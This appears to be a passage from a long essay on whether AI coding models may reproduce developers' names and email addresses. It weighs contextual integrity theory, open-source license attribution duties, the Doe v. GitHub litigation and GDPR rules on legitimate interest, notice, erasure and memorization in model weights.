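Developers disagree about some uses of their addresses. In October 2022 kernel developers were discussing how to involve more people in their bug tracker. Artem Tashkinov doubted that enough of them would sign up voluntarily, and noted that people in the thread had repeatedly raised concerns about even collecting addresses from the public Git logs. Steven Rostedt (2022) saw no problem with emailing every developer one invitation, since anyone uninterested could ignore it.

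Readers had a similar argument in the comments on *A plan for the kernel Bugzilla* (2022), an article on the Linux news site LWN. One didn't want anyone added to a mailing list without permission. Another guessed that people in the kernel's list of maintainers have given strangers some permission to send them bug reports.

These arguments are about mass invitations and automatic subscriptions. They don't apply to clearer cases, such as a single user writing to a maintainer about a bug. For practices with no settled norm, Nissenbaum, in her 2019 paper, allows the analyst to skip the comparison with past practice and consider interests, values and purposes directly.

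That reply depends heavily on the second stage, which critics consider too vague. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, the law professor Mihailis Diamantis (2025) imagines a neutral judge trying to apply it. The judge has to weigh freedom, democracy, efficiency, security and other values, which the theory does not rank. People can also dispute what the context is, and Diamantis thinks this could cause even more trouble. Nissenbaum compares searching the web to using a library, but Google could say that its users are customers of a commercial service, and the judge has no obvious way to choose between the descriptions.

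The same could happen in the person look-up. Ada could say that her address belongs to the context of open-source collaboration, while an AI company could say that it runs something like a phone book. Both descriptions are partly right, but they lead to different answers. The choice of context matters less in the other three cases. For example, Ada's name doesn't belong on a file she didn't write, whatever one calls the context.

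### A bias toward existing practice

The theory treats any departure from established norms as suspect, a starting point that *Privacy in Context* itself calls "inherently conservative". Applied alone, this presumption would rule out useful new practices along with harmful ones. Nissenbaum argues that existing norms deserve some deference because they usually reflect a compromise between many people's interests, but that a new practice should replace them if it does better. The contact request is an example, since a new sender takes over a familiar job and most people involved benefit.

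Diamantis has a different worry, that harmful practices will become established. When consumers win a privacy case, a company can change the practice slightly and try again. When the company wins, the practice continues, people get used to it, and it becomes part of the background against which judges assess the next case. If chatbots gave out developers' addresses for ten years, someone applying the theory in 2036 might conclude that developers expect it.

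Nissenbaum anticipates part of this. She grants that critics may call her picture of norms naive, because powerful people can entrench practices that suit them, and she hopes that the second-stage evaluation will expose such cases. That works only if somebody carries out the evaluation fairly. Diamantis is writing about courts, where the judge is supposed to be neutral. When an AI company decides what its own model may say about Ada, it is judging its own conduct, and a vague test gives it more room to favor itself. Specific written rules, such as the kernel's rule on tags, offer some protection, because a company can't change them by ignoring them for long enough.

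### Who the sender is

The table of the four cases lists the sender as changed in each one but does not identify the new sender. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu notice the same gap in the work of researchers who treat an AI agent as the sender without specifying its role in the context. A doctor or a maintainer has a role that comes with duties, but it is not obvious that a general-purpose chatbot does.

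Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, trace the difficulty to models that serve many purposes. Developers used to build each system for one application, so they could choose privacy rules to suit its context. The same language model now corrects grammar, gives medical guidance and writes code, which makes a single rule for everything tempting. In the research they reviewed, more than three-quarters of 31 papers proposed protections meant for every use of a language model, and all 11 of the publicly available tools they found were for general chatbot use. They studied the privacy of what users type into a model and excluded the extraction of training data, but a provider deciding how its model should treat authors' addresses faces the same temptation to use a single rule.

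For most purposes it makes sense to treat the provider as the sender, because it chooses the training data, decides whether to redact it and can filter the answers. The provider sends the information through the model, much as it would send an email through a mail server. This also separates two flows that are easy to confuse. First, the provider receives Ada's details from a hosting site. If that site is GitHub, its limits on the purposes for which the details may be used apply. The provider then passes the details to a user.

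A coding agent is different because it acts for the person who runs it. If the agent adds "Tested-by: Ada Example" to a patch and a developer submits it, the project treats the developer as the sender, and the developer is responsible for asking Ada before including her name.

Who counts as the sender affects who should answer for a mistake more than whether there was one. The look-up is doubtful because of who receives the address and on what terms, and the new file is wrong because of what is in its header. But responsibility matters in practice. When someone runs a downloadable model on their own laptop and it prints Ada's address from memory, the company that trained it can't see the request or block the answer. The company could have protected her only before releasing the model, by removing her address from the training data or training the model to decline such requests.

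## The view that credit must travel with the code

People who hold this view think a model wrongs Ada when it reproduces her ring buffer without her copyright notice, even though the omission reveals nothing about her. She charged no money for the function, and her main condition was that her name stay on it. Anyone who copies the code and drops her name gets the benefit without meeting that condition.

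A US appeals court accepted much of this reasoning in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). Robert Jacobsen ran an open-source project for controlling model railroads. A company copied some of its files into a commercial product without the authors' names, the copyright notices or any mention of the source. The court held that the license terms could be conditions on the permission to copy, so someone who ignored them could be infringing copyright. It also observed that authors who charge nothing can still gain from open licensing, for instance by building a reputation.

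Xu, Gao and colleagues (2024) point out in *LiCoEval* that open-source authors publish their code so that people will reuse it, but object to reuse that ignores the license. The paper quotes a developer who accused GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, of "emitting large chunks of my copyrighted code, with no attribution, no LGPL license."

Some authors don't mind if their code is reused without credit, and they can choose a license such as MIT-0, a version of the MIT License that doesn't require people to keep the notice. Ada's choice of the ordinary MIT License is therefore some evidence that she wants credit, but not strong evidence, since many people pick that license just because it is short and familiar.

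### What four common licenses require

The table summarizes what someone has to keep when passing on source code.

| License | What has to stay | Other rules about names and changes |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | The copyright notice and the permission text, in all copies or "substantial portions" | None |
| BSD (three-clause) | The copyright notice, the conditions and the disclaimer | Nobody may use the names of the copyright holder or contributors to promote derived products without written permission |
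| Apache 2.0 | All copyright, patent, trademark and attribution notices that pertain to the code used, the credits in the project's NOTICE file if it has one, and a copy of the license | Changed files must carry a notice of the change |
| GPL, version 3 | An appropriate copyright notice, the notices about the license and the lack of warranty, and a copy of the license | Changed versions must carry a dated notice of the change, and authors may add a term that requires credit |

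The GPL is also a copyleft license, so anyone who distributes a modified version has to license it on the same terms. The other three are permissive, so companies can use the code in closed products, but they still have to keep the notices. Training a model only on permissively licensed code therefore avoids the copyleft problem but leaves the problem of credit unsolved.

These duties protect the notice in the file, which names the copyright holder. If Ada wrote the ring buffer at work, the holder is probably her employer, and her own name may appear only in the commit log. None of the four licenses requires someone who copies a function to copy the log. Some projects put "Copyright The Ring Buffer Authors" in every header and list the people in an AUTHORS file, so an exact copy of the header doesn't include any individual's name.

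Giving credit also becomes more burdensome as the number of authors grows. The original BSD license required anyone who advertised a product containing the code to print an acknowledgment in the advertisement. Other projects copied the clause and put in their own names, and Richard Stallman, who started the GNU project, counted 75 such acknowledgments in a 1997 version of the operating system NetBSD. The University of California dropped the clause in 1999. A program assembled from hundreds of model-written functions could have a similar problem if each function came with its own notice.

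### Whether the address is part of the notice

Ada's copyright line reads "Copyright (c) 2019 Ada Example <ada@example.org>". The MIT License requires people to include "the above copyright notice", and the simplest way to comply is to copy the whole line, including the address. The Apache License similarly requires people to retain copyright notices, which they have not really done if they delete half of one.

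The duty to give credit can reasonably be read as covering an author's name but not contact details. US copyright law defines a copyright notice by three elements: the symbol or the word "Copyright", the year of first publication and the owner's name. An address isn't one of them. The GPL requires only an "appropriate" copyright notice, and its instructions to authors list contact details as a separate item to add to the file. On this reading, a model meets the requirement if it prints "Copyright (c) 2019 Ada Example" with the license text.

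Courts don't seem to have settled whether an author's address must stay with the name, perhaps because few authors would sue someone who dropped only the address. The name gives most of the credit, while the address mainly helps people reach the author.

### How much code is a "substantial portion"

The MIT License does not define the phrase. Suppose a user asks for a function that adds a character to a ring buffer, and the model writes this:

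```
int rb_push(struct rb *b, char c) {
    if (b->len == b->cap) return -1;
    b->buf[(b->head + b->len++) % b->cap] = c;
    return 0;
}
```

Ada's library may contain the same five lines, but many other libraries may too, because there are few sensible ways to write this function. Copyright doesn't protect code when the task dictates how to write it. If nothing in the passage belongs to Ada, the user doesn't need a license from her or have to include her notice. The same is true if the copying counts as fair use, the US exception for certain unlicensed uses.

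Length alone doesn't determine whether copied code infringes copyright. In *Oracle v. Google*, a US appeals court held in 2014 that copying nine lines, a function called rangeCheck, was enough to infringe, although they were a tiny part of the Java code at issue. Germany's statute on upload platforms treats up to 160 characters of a text as a minor use. *LLMs and Memorization* borrows that figure as a threshold for spotting possible infringement in the output of language models. The function above has about 135 characters, so it would fall just below the threshold.

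The amount matters only if the model copied the code. To establish copying, courts usually look for access to the original plus substantial similarity. Since most AI companies don't disclose their training data, access is hard to prove. Xu and colleagues therefore rely on another legal test, "striking similarity", which is met when two works are so alike that independent creation is ruled out. Courts consider how unusual or complex the shared part is and whether both works contain the same mistakes. If the model reproduced a misspelled comment from Ada's file, that would be better evidence of copying than the five lines.

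Xu and colleagues used WizardCoder, a model whose training data is public, to find out what striking similarity looks like in code. They tested it on 10,000 Python functions from that data and on other functions that were almost certainly not in it, because they came from projects whose restrictive licenses had kept them out. For each function, they gave WizardCoder everything above the body, including any comments in the file header, and had it write the body. The similarity between its version and the original on unseen functions shows how close a model gets without copying, and a much closer match suggests copying. They left out functions with bodies of six lines or fewer as too trivial, which would exclude the ring-buffer example.

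### Moral rights

Many countries also give authors rights that don't depend on a license. Under Article 6bis of the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, authors can claim authorship of their work and object to changes that would harm their honor or reputation. They keep these "moral rights" even after they sell the copyright. Later treaties protect computer programs as literary works, so Ada seems to qualify.

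National laws are less generous to programmers. Britain gives most authors a right to be named, but that right doesn't cover computer programs. France lets programmers keep the right to their name but limits their power to object when someone who has acquired the rights to the software modifies it. Canada gives authors a right to be associated with their work by name or pseudonym where reasonable, and a right to remain anonymous. The United States grants an explicit right of attribution only for certain works of visual art. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property doesn't require countries to follow Article 6bis, so they face little pressure to do more.

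Moral rights fit the argument about credit better than licenses do, because they belong to the person who wrote the code rather than to whoever holds the copyright. But they only weakly support a worldwide duty on AI companies to give credit, because a programmer's right to be named depends on where she tries to enforce it.

### Copyright management information

US law restricts the removal of authors' names. Section 1202 of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, added by the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, protects "copyright management information". This includes a work's title, its terms of use, and the name of its author or owner, along with "other identifying information" about them.

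Section 1202(b) prohibits people from intentionally removing or altering copyright management information, such as an author's name, without authority, and from distributing copies when they know that someone has removed it. They must also know, or in a civil suit have reasonable grounds to know, that the act will induce, enable, facilitate or conceal an infringement. Authors who win can choose statutory damages of $2,500 to $25,000 per violation instead of proving a loss. At the minimum rate, a million violations would cost $2.5 billion.

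An email address in a copyright line probably counts as identifying information about the author. On a similar question, the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, held in August that a web address can be copyright management information, but only if it clearly conveys what the statute lists. Ada's email address directly after her name would seem to pass that test, while a colleague's address in an error log would not. The U.S. Code's definition of copyright management information excludes personal details about a work's users, but not about its authors.

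### *Doe v. GitHub*

In 2022 a group of anonymous programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI over Copilot. Judge Eric Miller's opinion in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.* (2026) summarizes their complaint. The programmers had published code on GitHub under licenses that commonly require attribution. They alleged that Copilot sometimes produced exact copies of its training code, and gave examples in which it had reproduced their own code "essentially verbatim". They argued that Copilot violated section 1202(b) by leaving out the copyright notices and license terms.

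The trial judge dismissed this claim in June 2024 because the programmers had not pointed to identical copies. On appeal, the question was whether the section contains an "identicality" requirement, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Doe 1 v. Github*. The programmers' *Doe 1 Appellant Brief* (2025) argues from the statute's text, context and purpose that there is no such requirement. If only identical copies counted, someone could rename one variable, delete the author's name and escape liability.

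The companies called identicality a strawman and argued that what mattered was whether anyone had removed information from an existing work. Groups representing authors and publishers filed a brief for the programmers, while technology trade groups and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights organization, supported the companies. Mullin (2026), writing for the foundation in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, describes the suit as an attempt to stretch a narrow provision into a new source of liability.

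On September 16, 2026, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal. It found that the programmers had standing to sue, because they plausibly faced a substantial risk of injury, but had not stated a valid claim. Miller explains that, by the programmers' own allegations, Copilot creates new works that never contained the information, rather than removing it from a copy. CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026), by a trade group that had filed a brief supporting the companies, acknowledges that the decision isn't a blanket defense. Close similarity can still be circumstantial evidence that someone removed a notice.

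The court did not rule on the programmers' other theory, that the companies removed the notices while training the models, because it considered that argument forfeited. The unresolved question matters to any developer who redacts license headers before training, since redaction does remove a name from an existing copy. In 2025 a federal judge in New York let the news site The Intercept pursue a claim of this kind against OpenAI. A developer who redacts headers to protect privacy could reply that they had no reason to expect the redaction to facilitate infringement.

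The programmers' two claims for breach of contract were not part of the appeal, and as of December 2026 they are the only claims left in the case. They relate more directly to the argument about credit, because a license can require a notice even when section 1202 does not.

Coding agents may also be harder to defend than the version of Copilot described in the complaint. An agent that opens Ada's file and copies a function into the user's project without the header is working from an existing copy. That looks more like removal than a model's word-by-word prediction does, though a court would still have to find the necessary intent and knowledge.

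Even a complete victory for the companies would not show that leaving out credit is harmless. The Ninth Circuit decided only what Congress prohibited in one section of a statute. CCIA worries that a broader reading would expose individual users as well as AI companies to claims whenever their work resembled someone else's. That is a good reason not to award statutory damages for accidental resemblance, but a weak reason to leave out Ada's name when the source is known.

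### Credit to the wrong person

A duty to give credit is useful only if the credit is accurate. The licenses and laws that protect authors' names also limit how those names can be used.

The BSD license requires a company that uses Ada's code to keep her name in the notice, but forbids it from using her name to promote its product without written permission. The Apache License lets people leave out notices that do not pertain to the part they took. This is sensible but hard to apply, because the header of a file with five copyright holders rarely shows who wrote the one function a model reproduces. The GPL requires people to mark modified versions, partly so that users won't blame earlier authors for later mistakes. If a model copies Ada's function, introduces a bug and prints her notice without mentioning the change, it attributes the bug to her.

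In the new-file case, American law gives Ada limited help. Section 1202(a) bans false copyright management information, but only when someone provides it knowingly and with intent to assist or hide infringement. A user who doesn't notice that the model has invented a header meets neither condition. British law helps her more. Its right against false attribution covers literary works, which include computer programs, and the exception that denies programmers a right to be named does not apply to it. In Britain, Ada may therefore be unable to insist on credit for a program she wrote, but able to object if someone publishes another person's program under her name.

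When a model is unsure who wrote something, the two duties conflict. Suppose it believes with probability p that Ada is the author. Let B be the harm of leaving out credit she is due, and C the harm of crediting her falsely. Printing her name is better than staying silent when

pB > (1 − p)C, or p > C/(B + C).

If a false credit is three times as bad as a missing one, the model should name an author only when it is more than 75% sure who wrote the code. A false credit may be worse because it can hurt both the person named and the real author, while a missing one hurts only the author. The numbers are only illustrative, and the threshold applies only if the model has to choose between giving a name and giving nothing. It could instead warn that the code may come from an existing project and recommend a search, or look for the source itself.

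### Authors who change their minds

The four software licenses have no procedure for an author who no longer wants credit. If Ada asked a company to take her name off its copy of her library, the MIT License would still require the company to keep the notice. In practice, she could solve this by giving the company permission to remove her name, at least if she owns the copyright. A company that wanted to follow the license exactly might still hesitate, particularly if other people's names were on the same line.

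Creative Commons BY 4.0, a license used mainly for text, images and data, handles this better. It requires credit but lets the creator choose a pseudonym. If the licensor asks, people who share the work must remove the credit "to the extent reasonably practicable". Credit can take any form reasonable for the medium, including a link to a page with the required details. The license does not grant privacy or publicity rights, so nobody can treat it as permission to use a creator's personal details for other purposes.

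Creative Commons recommends against using its licenses for software, but some code is released under them anyway. Answers posted on the programming site Stack Overflow since May 2018 are under a related license, BY-SA 4.0, which has the same removal clause. A model that repeats a long snippet from one of those answers may therefore have to credit its author, then leave the credit out if the author later asks.

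This is a good way to reconcile credit with privacy, because the person with the most at stake decides. It works less well for a trained model. A website's owner can delete a name within minutes, but a model's developer would have to block the name in the model's output or retrain the model, and could often argue that neither is "reasonably practicable".

### Whether models state licenses correctly

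Xu and colleagues tested whether 14 language models give correct license information when their output closely matches existing code. Even for the best-performing models, 0.88% to 2.01% of the output was strikingly similar to existing open-source code. Most models failed to give accurate license information for this code. They did worst on copyleft code, for which only Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed some ability to name the right license.

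Even a rate of 1% means ten functions in every thousand, and a user who doesn't know which ten they are can't comply with their licenses. The rate may be lower in everyday programming, because a test of this kind uses functions that already exist in public code. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are poor evidence of how well current models identify licenses, but they do show that a model can reproduce code without its license.

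*On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers had ChatGPT write more than 70,000 methods, the functions that make up a Java program, and compared them with copyleft code using JPlag, a plagiarism detector. ChatGPT only occasionally mirrored copyleft code closely, but it did so more often when the prompt contained more surrounding code. The researchers looked at cases where the user's file matched an open-source original except for one missing method, and cases where only the short methods that read or set a value matched.

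The risk of reproducing licensed code is highest when an agent works inside a copy of an open-source project, but giving credit is also easiest there because the correct notice is usually in the same file or folder.

### Matching the output against public code

When there is no such file, software can look for the source by comparing what the model wrote with an index of existing code. This removes the need to rely on the model to recall names correctly.

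Li and colleagues built a tool of this kind for StarCoder and included it in a demonstration for the code editor VS Code. A quick check first estimates whether the generated text was in the training data. If it was, the tool searches an index of that data with BM25, a standard method that ranks documents by the words they share with a query. BM25 gives rare words more weight, so an unusual function name counts for more than "return" or "int". The user can then open the matching file and read its header.

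According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot compares a suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in all, with public code on GitHub. Users or their employers can block suggestions that match. If they allow matches, Copilot can show links to the repositories that contain the code, along with the repositories' licenses. GitHub has said that less than 1% of suggestions match.

The 150-character cutoff is a compromise. A much shorter passage would match thousands of unrelated projects, as the ring-buffer function probably would, while a longer cutoff would miss short but distinctive code. A text comparison may also find nothing if the model renames Ada's variables or translates her function from C to Python, although the result could still be a derivative work.

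These tools also have limited coverage. StarCoder's tool can search only StarCoder's training data, and a company that keeps its data secret would find the approach hard to copy. GitHub's index covers public code on GitHub, so it can miss projects hosted elsewhere, and GitHub updates it only periodically. *CodeGenLink* (2025) presents a separate tool for finding the likely origin and license of generated code, which could help users whose model has no index.

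A match also shows where the code occurs, which may not be where it began. If someone copied Ada's function into their own repository in 2020 and replaced her header with theirs, the tool may return that copy first. Popular code can have hundreds of copies under inconsistent licenses. Commit dates might help find the earliest copy, but Git lets anyone enter any date or name.

Despite these problems, a link to a matching file has clear advantages over a name recalled from memory, because the user can check the code against the source and see the repository's current notice. A link may not satisfy the license, however. Creative Commons BY 4.0 expressly allows one, but the MIT License requires the notice to be in the copy itself, so the user, or an agent acting for them, still has to open the file and copy the notice.

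## The view that published details stay legally protected in Europe

In the European Union, Ada's name and email address are personal data, and she keeps legal rights over them after publishing them. Her MIT License lets a company copy her code, but it doesn't settle what the company may do with those details. Her rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It binds AI companies with offices in the EU and many companies elsewhere that offer services to people there.

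On this view, a model may sometimes repeat Ada's address, but the company behind it needs a legal ground for doing so, must tell people how it uses their data, and must respond if Ada objects. California's privacy act, by contrast, mostly stops protecting information once a person has made it public.

### Why a published address is still personal data

Article 4 of the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, which includes published information. Ada's header names her, so it clearly qualifies. Work addresses count too. In April 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a Czech case, that the names, signatures and contact details of people who represent companies are personal data. A GitHub no-reply address usually counts because the username in it points to one account holder. A shared address such as bugs@example.org usually doesn't count.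 The GDPR also doesn't cover authors who have died.

The Court has ruled on published data several times, mostly under the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced. *Lindqvist*, decided in 2003, was about a volunteer in a Swedish parish who put her colleagues' names, phone numbers and hobbies on a website. The Court held that she had processed personal data, and that she couldn't rely on the exemption for private household activities because anyone on the internet could read the pages. By the same reasoning, the law applies to a maintainer who posts an AUTHORS file, even if the project is a hobby.

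*Satamedia* (2008) concerned two Finnish companies that had copied public tax records. One printed the incomes of about 1.2 million people in a newspaper, and the other let anyone text a person's name and receive that person's tax details. The EU's Court of Justice held that data-protection law still applied, because a general exemption for published information would largely deprive the law of its effect. It left open whether the companies could rely on a separate exemption for journalism. Finnish authorities later banned the bulk publication, and the European Court of Human Rights upheld the ban in 2017.

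*Google Spain*, decided in 2014, is the closest case to the person look-up. In 1998 a newspaper had lawfully printed notices about the forced sale of a man's property to pay his debts, and they still appeared in searches for his name. The Court held that Google could be required to remove those links from searches for his name even if the newspaper kept the pages online. It reasoned that a search by name gives a structured overview of someone's life, which affects them more than a single page does. Ada may therefore be able to object to a service that gives her address to anyone who types her name, even if the header stays lawfully in her repository.

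### The "manifestly made public" exception

Article 9 of the GDPR bans the processing of special categories of data, such as health, religion, political opinions, trade-union membership and sexual orientation, with exceptions that include data the person has "manifestly made public". People often mistake this exception for a general exemption from the GDPR for any data a person has made public. An ordinary email address is not in a special category, so neither the ban nor the exception applies to it.

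Even for special categories, the exception lifts only the extra ban. The company still needs one of the ordinary legal grounds in Article 6 and has to follow the rest of the regulation. In October 2024, the Court decided a case in which the privacy campaigner Max Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. It held that this did not entitle Meta to process other data about his orientation, obtained from outside apps and websites, to personalize advertising.

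Repositories contain some data of this kind. A commit message may mention that a colleague is off sick, and the credits file of a political party's app may reveal its contributors' political opinions. Someone else wrote the commit message, so the sick colleague hasn't made the information public, and the exception would not help a company that processed it.

### Legitimate interest in training

A company that trains on millions of repositories can't practically ask every author for consent and usually has no contract with them, so it normally relies on legitimate interest as its legal ground. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, explained in its Opinion 28/2024 how this ground applies to AI models. A company can use it only if it has a legitimate interest, the processing is necessary for that interest, and the interests and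 rights of the people concerned don't override it.

Building a coding assistant easily passes the first step, which requires an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real. In October 2024 the Court of Justice held that a purely commercial interest can qualify, in a case about a Dutch tennis association that had sold its members' details to sponsors. But the Court pointed out that the association could have asked its members first, which made it doubtful that the disclosure was necessary.

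Necessity is the hardest step for Ada's header. A model needs a lot of code to learn to write a ring buffer, but it doesn't need her address. The StarCoder team trained a capable model after running software to redact personal details, so a less intrusive method exists. A company can reply that redaction misses some addresses and damages some code, which may excuse the misses but is a poor reason not to redact at all. The company has a better case for keeping names, since a model trained without real copyright notices may be worse at giving credit.

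The final step is to weigh the company's interests against Ada's. In *ASNEF*, a Spanish case from 2011, the Court accepted that the seriousness of an intrusion can depend on whether the data already appear in public sources. This is the best support in EU law for the view that anyone may repeat published details, although it makes publication only one factor among several. Ada's address is also not very sensitive, which favours the company. In Ada's favour, she has no relationship with the company and may not know that it has her data.

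Much depends on what Ada could reasonably expect. Under the Board's opinion, regulators should consider whether the data were public, the context in which people posted them and whether they knew that the data were online. A line about AI in a company's privacy policy does not prove that people expected their data to be used this way. A beginner who never noticed Git attaching an email address to each commit has a stronger complaint than Ada, who typed hers into a header. The date also matters. In 2019 few programmers had reason to think that their headers would be used to train a chatbot, but someone who publishes a header in 2026 can hardly be surprised. If expectations simply follow industry practice, harmful practices can become established, as Diamantis fears.

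The French regulator, the CNIL, published more practical guidance on scraping in June 2025. It says developers should decide in advance what data they need, delete irrelevant data, and exclude sites that refuse scraping through a CAPTCHA or a robots.txt file, which lists pages automated programs should avoid. The CNIL considers the kind of website and its restrictions, as well as whether the page is public, when judging what people can reasonably expect. It also suggests extra protections, such as anonymizing data soon after collection and letting people object before training begins.

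In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne accepted legitimate interest as a legal basis for Meta to train on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts, and refused a consumer group's request for an urgent order to stop the training. The court took into account that Meta had announced its plans, that users could object or make their posts private, and that the data did not include direct identifiers such as users' names and email addresses. Those reasons support training on Ada's code after redaction much more strongly than training on her unredacted header, particularly as she may have no account with the company through which to object.

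### Legitimate interest in the output

Showing Ada's address to a user is a separate use of it, so the company has to apply the test again. It would assess each type of answer once, so it wouldn't have to repeat the test every time an answer includes a copyright line.

In the contact request, the company can rely on the user's interest in reporting a bug, because the GDPR allows for the interests of third parties. Giving the address is necessary only if no issue tracker or shared mailbox would work as well. If her contact details appear only in her header, giving the address is probably lawful, since she put it there for this purpose.

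The copied-code case is similar. The user has an interest in complying with the license, and printing Ada's name is necessary for that. Whether her address is also necessary depends on whether it is part of the copyright notice, which is unsettled. The intrusion is small either way.

Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate, and the new file fails this test because its header credits Ada with someone else's code. Nobody has a legitimate interest in that false information. Article 16 gives Ada a right to have it corrected, although she would first have to find out that the file exists. If a model invents an address that happens to identify a real stranger, that person can make the same complaint.

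An AI company can defend the person look-up by comparing itself to a search engine. *Google Spain* required Google to consider requests to remove results for a name, but not to get permission before showing them. A company could likewise give out public addresses by default and stop when someone objects. But a search engine has to index pages to be useful, while a coding assistant is useful without telling users where to reach Ada. And if a user gives no reason for wanting her address, the company has little to weigh against her interests.

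In December 2024 the French regulator CNIL fined the French company Kaspr €240,000. Kaspr's browser extension gave paying customers the contact details of people whose LinkedIn profiles they visited, using a database of about 160 million contacts. The most serious breach involved people who had restricted who could see their details on LinkedIn, so the fine doesn't show that giving out a fully public address is unlawful. But the CNIL also found that Kaspr had kept data for too long and had not informed people properly, and an AI company could do both with public addresses.

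### Telling the authors

Under Article 14, a company that gets personal data from somewhere other than the person concerned has to tell that person who the company is, why it is using the data, where the data came from and what rights they have, normally within a month. The company can skip the individual notice if giving it would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, but it then has to protect people in other ways, such as by publishing the information.

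AI companies generally publish a notice on their websites. This is reasonable for most scraped text, because the company doesn't know how to contact the people in it, but the personal data in Ada's header are her contact details.

In 2019 Poland's data protection regulator fined the business-information company Bisnode about €220,000. Bisnode had copied details of more than six million people from public registers. It emailed the roughly 90,000 whose email addresses it had and put a notice on its website for the rest, arguing that letters would cost too much. The regulator did not accept the notice as a substitute for contacting people directly. It reported that more than 12,000 of those emailed, or about 13%, had objected. This suggests that many people object to the reuse of public data once they learn of it, though the people in the registers were business owners, not programmers.

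An AI company could answer that mass email would be worse than the problem. Developers complained about the 2016 list of commit addresses, and many old addresses no longer reach their owners. The CNIL accepts that a general notice can be enough for scraped data if it describes the sources. For code, a useful notice would at least name the hosting sites and datasets, so that Ada could tell whether her project was likely to be in them.

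### Erasure and objection in a Git history

Two further articles let Ada act after a company has started using her details. Under Article 21, she can object to processing that relies on legitimate interest, for reasons relating to her particular situation, such as having a stalker. The company must then stop unless it can demonstrate compelling grounds that override her interests, or needs the data for legal claims. If it uses her address for direct marketing, she can object without giving a reason.

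Article 17 of the GDPR lets an open-source author demand that a company erase her details if she successfully objects to their use, if the company no longer needs them or if it processed them unlawfully. The company normally has a month to answer. The right has exceptions, including for freedom of expression, legal claims and archiving in the public interest.

Suppose Ada once contributed to an open-source project and now asks its maintainers to remove her old address. They can easily take it out of the current files, but removing it from the history would mean rewriting every later commit as well. They can reply that they need the record to show who certified each change. That is a good reason to keep her name and sign-off, but a weaker one to keep an address she stopped using ten years ago.

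The Court of Justice does not seem to have ruled on a Git history, but it has decided two related cases about company registers. In *Manni* (2017), an Italian businessman wanted a register to hide his link to a company that had gone bankrupt years earlier. The Court held that he had no general right to this, because people who deal with companies need the information, though countries could allow restrictions in exceptional cases. The second case, decided in October 2024, involved a Bulgarian register that had published a shareholder's home address and identity-card details, which the law didn't require. The Court held that the register could not refuse every request to erase such details just because the applicant had not supplied a redacted copy.

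Together, the cases suggest that a project may keep the details its record needs and should consider removing the rest. The comparison with company registers is imperfect, because countries set up those registers by law, while an open-source project writes its own rules. Ada's sign-off under the Developer Certificate of Origin helps the project, since she knew the record would be permanent, but it does not cancel her rights under the GDPR.

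If maintainers do have to erase something they made public, Article 17 also requires them to take reasonable steps to inform others who are processing it. They could write to the owners of large forks and perhaps to known dataset publishers, but they don't have to trace every clone.

### Whether a trained model contains personal data

Ada can ask an AI company to delete her address from its training set, which is an ordinary collection of files. Any right she has over the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, depends on whether they contain personal data.

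Hamburg's data-protection commissioner argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that language models do not store personal data. A model splits text into tokens, converts them to numbers and learns how they relate to one another. On this account, the weights hold no entry for Ada, and a model that prints her address is generating it from general patterns. The commissioner acknowledges that researchers can extract training data from models, but argues that such attacks may take disproportionate effort or be illegal, in which case they don't count under EU case law as a realistic way of identifying someone. The commissioner concludes that Ada's rights apply to a system's inputs and outputs, but not to the model itself.

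The European Data Protection Board took a different view five months later. In Opinion 28/2024, it said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if there is an insignificant risk both of somebody extracting the data from the model and of users obtaining it through their queries, intentionally or not. Regulators have to judge this model by model, using evidence such as extraction test results.

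The Board gives no figure for "insignificant", and what qualifies can depend on whether one counts per answer, per day or per author. Suppose a model gives 100 million answers a day and reveals an address from its training data in one answer in a million. It then reveals 100 addresses a day. If those came at random from ten million authors, any particular author would have a one in 100,000 chance of being affected on a given day.

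The Board has the better argument about memorized headers. Even the small model that Salerno and colleagues tested completed most of the repeated license passages exactly. This doesn't require an elaborate attack, since a programmer may type the first line of a header during ordinary work. A compressed file also stores text as numbers, so the fact that the model does this is not a convincing objection. Hamburg's account fits better for the many authors whose details appeared once and can't be recovered from the model.

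Courts have split over a similar question in copyright law. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained memorized song lyrics, because simple prompts could get the models to reproduce them. A week earlier, the High Court in London held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it, because it did not store them.

The disagreement makes little difference to Ada when a chatbot runs on a company's own servers, since both Hamburg and the Board would apply the GDPR to the output. It matters much more for models that anyone can download. Publishing the weights may amount to disclosing her address if they contain it. Otherwise, the duties fall mainly on whoever runs the model, who may be a hobbyist.

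The answer also affects businesses that use a model another company trained unlawfully. Hamburg's paper treats that use separately and says the earlier breach doesn't make it illegal. The Board expects the business to look into how the developer trained the model, unless the model is truly anonymous.

### What erasure can mean for trained weights

If Ada's request does cover the model's weights, the surest way to comply is to retrain the model without her data. This is expensive for one address, though a company that releases new models regularly can remove the address from the next model's training data. Researchers are also working on "unlearning", which adjusts a trained model to suppress particular content, but it can be hard to prove that the content is gone.

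The usual alternative is an output filter. The CNIL's 2025 guidance allows this when retraining would be disproportionate, and the CNIL prefers general rules that stop a model from revealing personal data over a simple list of people who have complained. The problem with such a list is that the company has to keep Ada's address to recognize it. The company can store a hash instead of the readable address and compare it with the hash of each address the model produces.

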